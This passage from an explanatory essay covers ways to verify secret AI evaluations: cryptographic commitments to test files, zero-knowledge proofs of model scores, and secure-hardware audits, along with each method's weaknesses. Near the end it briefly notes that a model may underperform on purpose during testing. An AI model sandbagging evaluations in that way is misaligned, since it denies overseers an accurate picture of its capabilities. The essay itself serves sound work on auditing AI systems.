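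A fake that let more neutrons through might add 3,600 bubbles instead of 3,000, for a total of 10,600. Random variation is only about 100, so the fake would stand out. The host could try to hide the difference by loading only 6,400 bubbles into one of the arrays. But the inspector would have an even chance of putting that array behind the template, where the total would come to only 9,400. Over five rounds, the host would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection. In 2016 the Princeton group showed that the method could tell apart different arrangements of metal cubes.

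The method proves that two objects match but not that the template is a real warhead, so the inspector has to choose the template carefully. If the template were a dummy, every matching dummy would pass.

### Committing to a secret test

A government agency could use a simpler tool, a cryptographic commitment, to prove that it had not changed a secret AI test. It would work like a sealed envelope:

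1. Before testing any model, the agency puts the questions, the marking rules and the threshold in one file, together with a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function and publishes the fingerprint with the date.
3. It tests the models and keeps the file secret.
4. When the contents are no longer dangerous, it releases the file. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the published one.

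The random number stops people from guessing the file's contents. If outsiders knew everything in the file except a whole-number threshold from 0% to 100%, they could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible files and see which one matched. A secret 256-bit random number makes this search infeasible.

To cheat, the agency would have to prepare two different files with the same fingerprint, such as one with a strict threshold and one with a lenient one. With a good 256-bit hash function, that would take about 2¹²⁸ operations, far beyond any known computer. The NSA designed the most common such function, SHA-256, which might worry people who remember Dual_EC_DRBG. The agency could also add a fingerprint made with SHA-3, which a European team designed and NIST selected through an open competition.

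The agency doesn't have to release all the questions at once either. It can fingerprint each question separately, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep pairing the results until one is left to publish. To prove later that a particular question was in the test, the agency releases that question, its random number and the fingerprint it was paired with at each level. A test of 200 questions requires at most eight such fingerprints. The agency could release harmless or outdated questions this way and keep the dangerous ones secret permanently.

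Commitments would take almost no effort to make, and they would address the worry that officials might quietly move the threshold to favour one company. They would also let auditors and judges confirm that the file an agency showed them was the one it had used.

But the agency can still refuse to open the file after committing to it, and some files may contain Restricted Data that will stay secret for many decades. An agency could also commit to several versions and later open the most flattering one. To prevent this, it would have to number its commitments in a public log and account for each one.

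### Proving a score

A commitment shows that the test did not change, but it doesn't show that a particular model got the reported score. Tobin South and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning. The developer commits to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and produces a proof that a model with those weights achieved a certain result on a given set of questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

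Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues presented zkLLM, which could produce a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, a test of 200 short questions would take up to 50 hours. Leading models are far larger, and a hacking test may involve thousands of steps, so the method is not yet practical for the tests that matter most to governments.

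Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read, then sign a statement of which program ran. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge used such hardware to run safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, while hiding the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a similar pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI, using a small public model as a stand-in. This arrangement could let an agency test a company's model without either side handing over its secrets.

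However, users must trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical possession of the machine. In October 2025, American researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD secure processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which either the agency or the developer would have in a government test, so inspectors from both sides might have to guard the computer.

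Even a perfect proof covers only the model and questions that were tested. The developer could release a different version to customers without being detected, unless someone compared the fingerprints of the two versions. A genuine score can also understate what the model can do, either because the testers made little effort to elicit its capabilities or because the model underperformed on purpose.

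A proof also cannot show that the test was a good one. An agency could commit to 200 trivial questions, run them on secure hardware and publish a valid proof that a dangerous model had scored below the threshold. Cryptographers agreed on what it would mean to break Skipjack, but experts agree much less on which questions show that a model would help somebody attack a power grid. People who understand the subject and do not work for the agency would therefore still have to read the questions.
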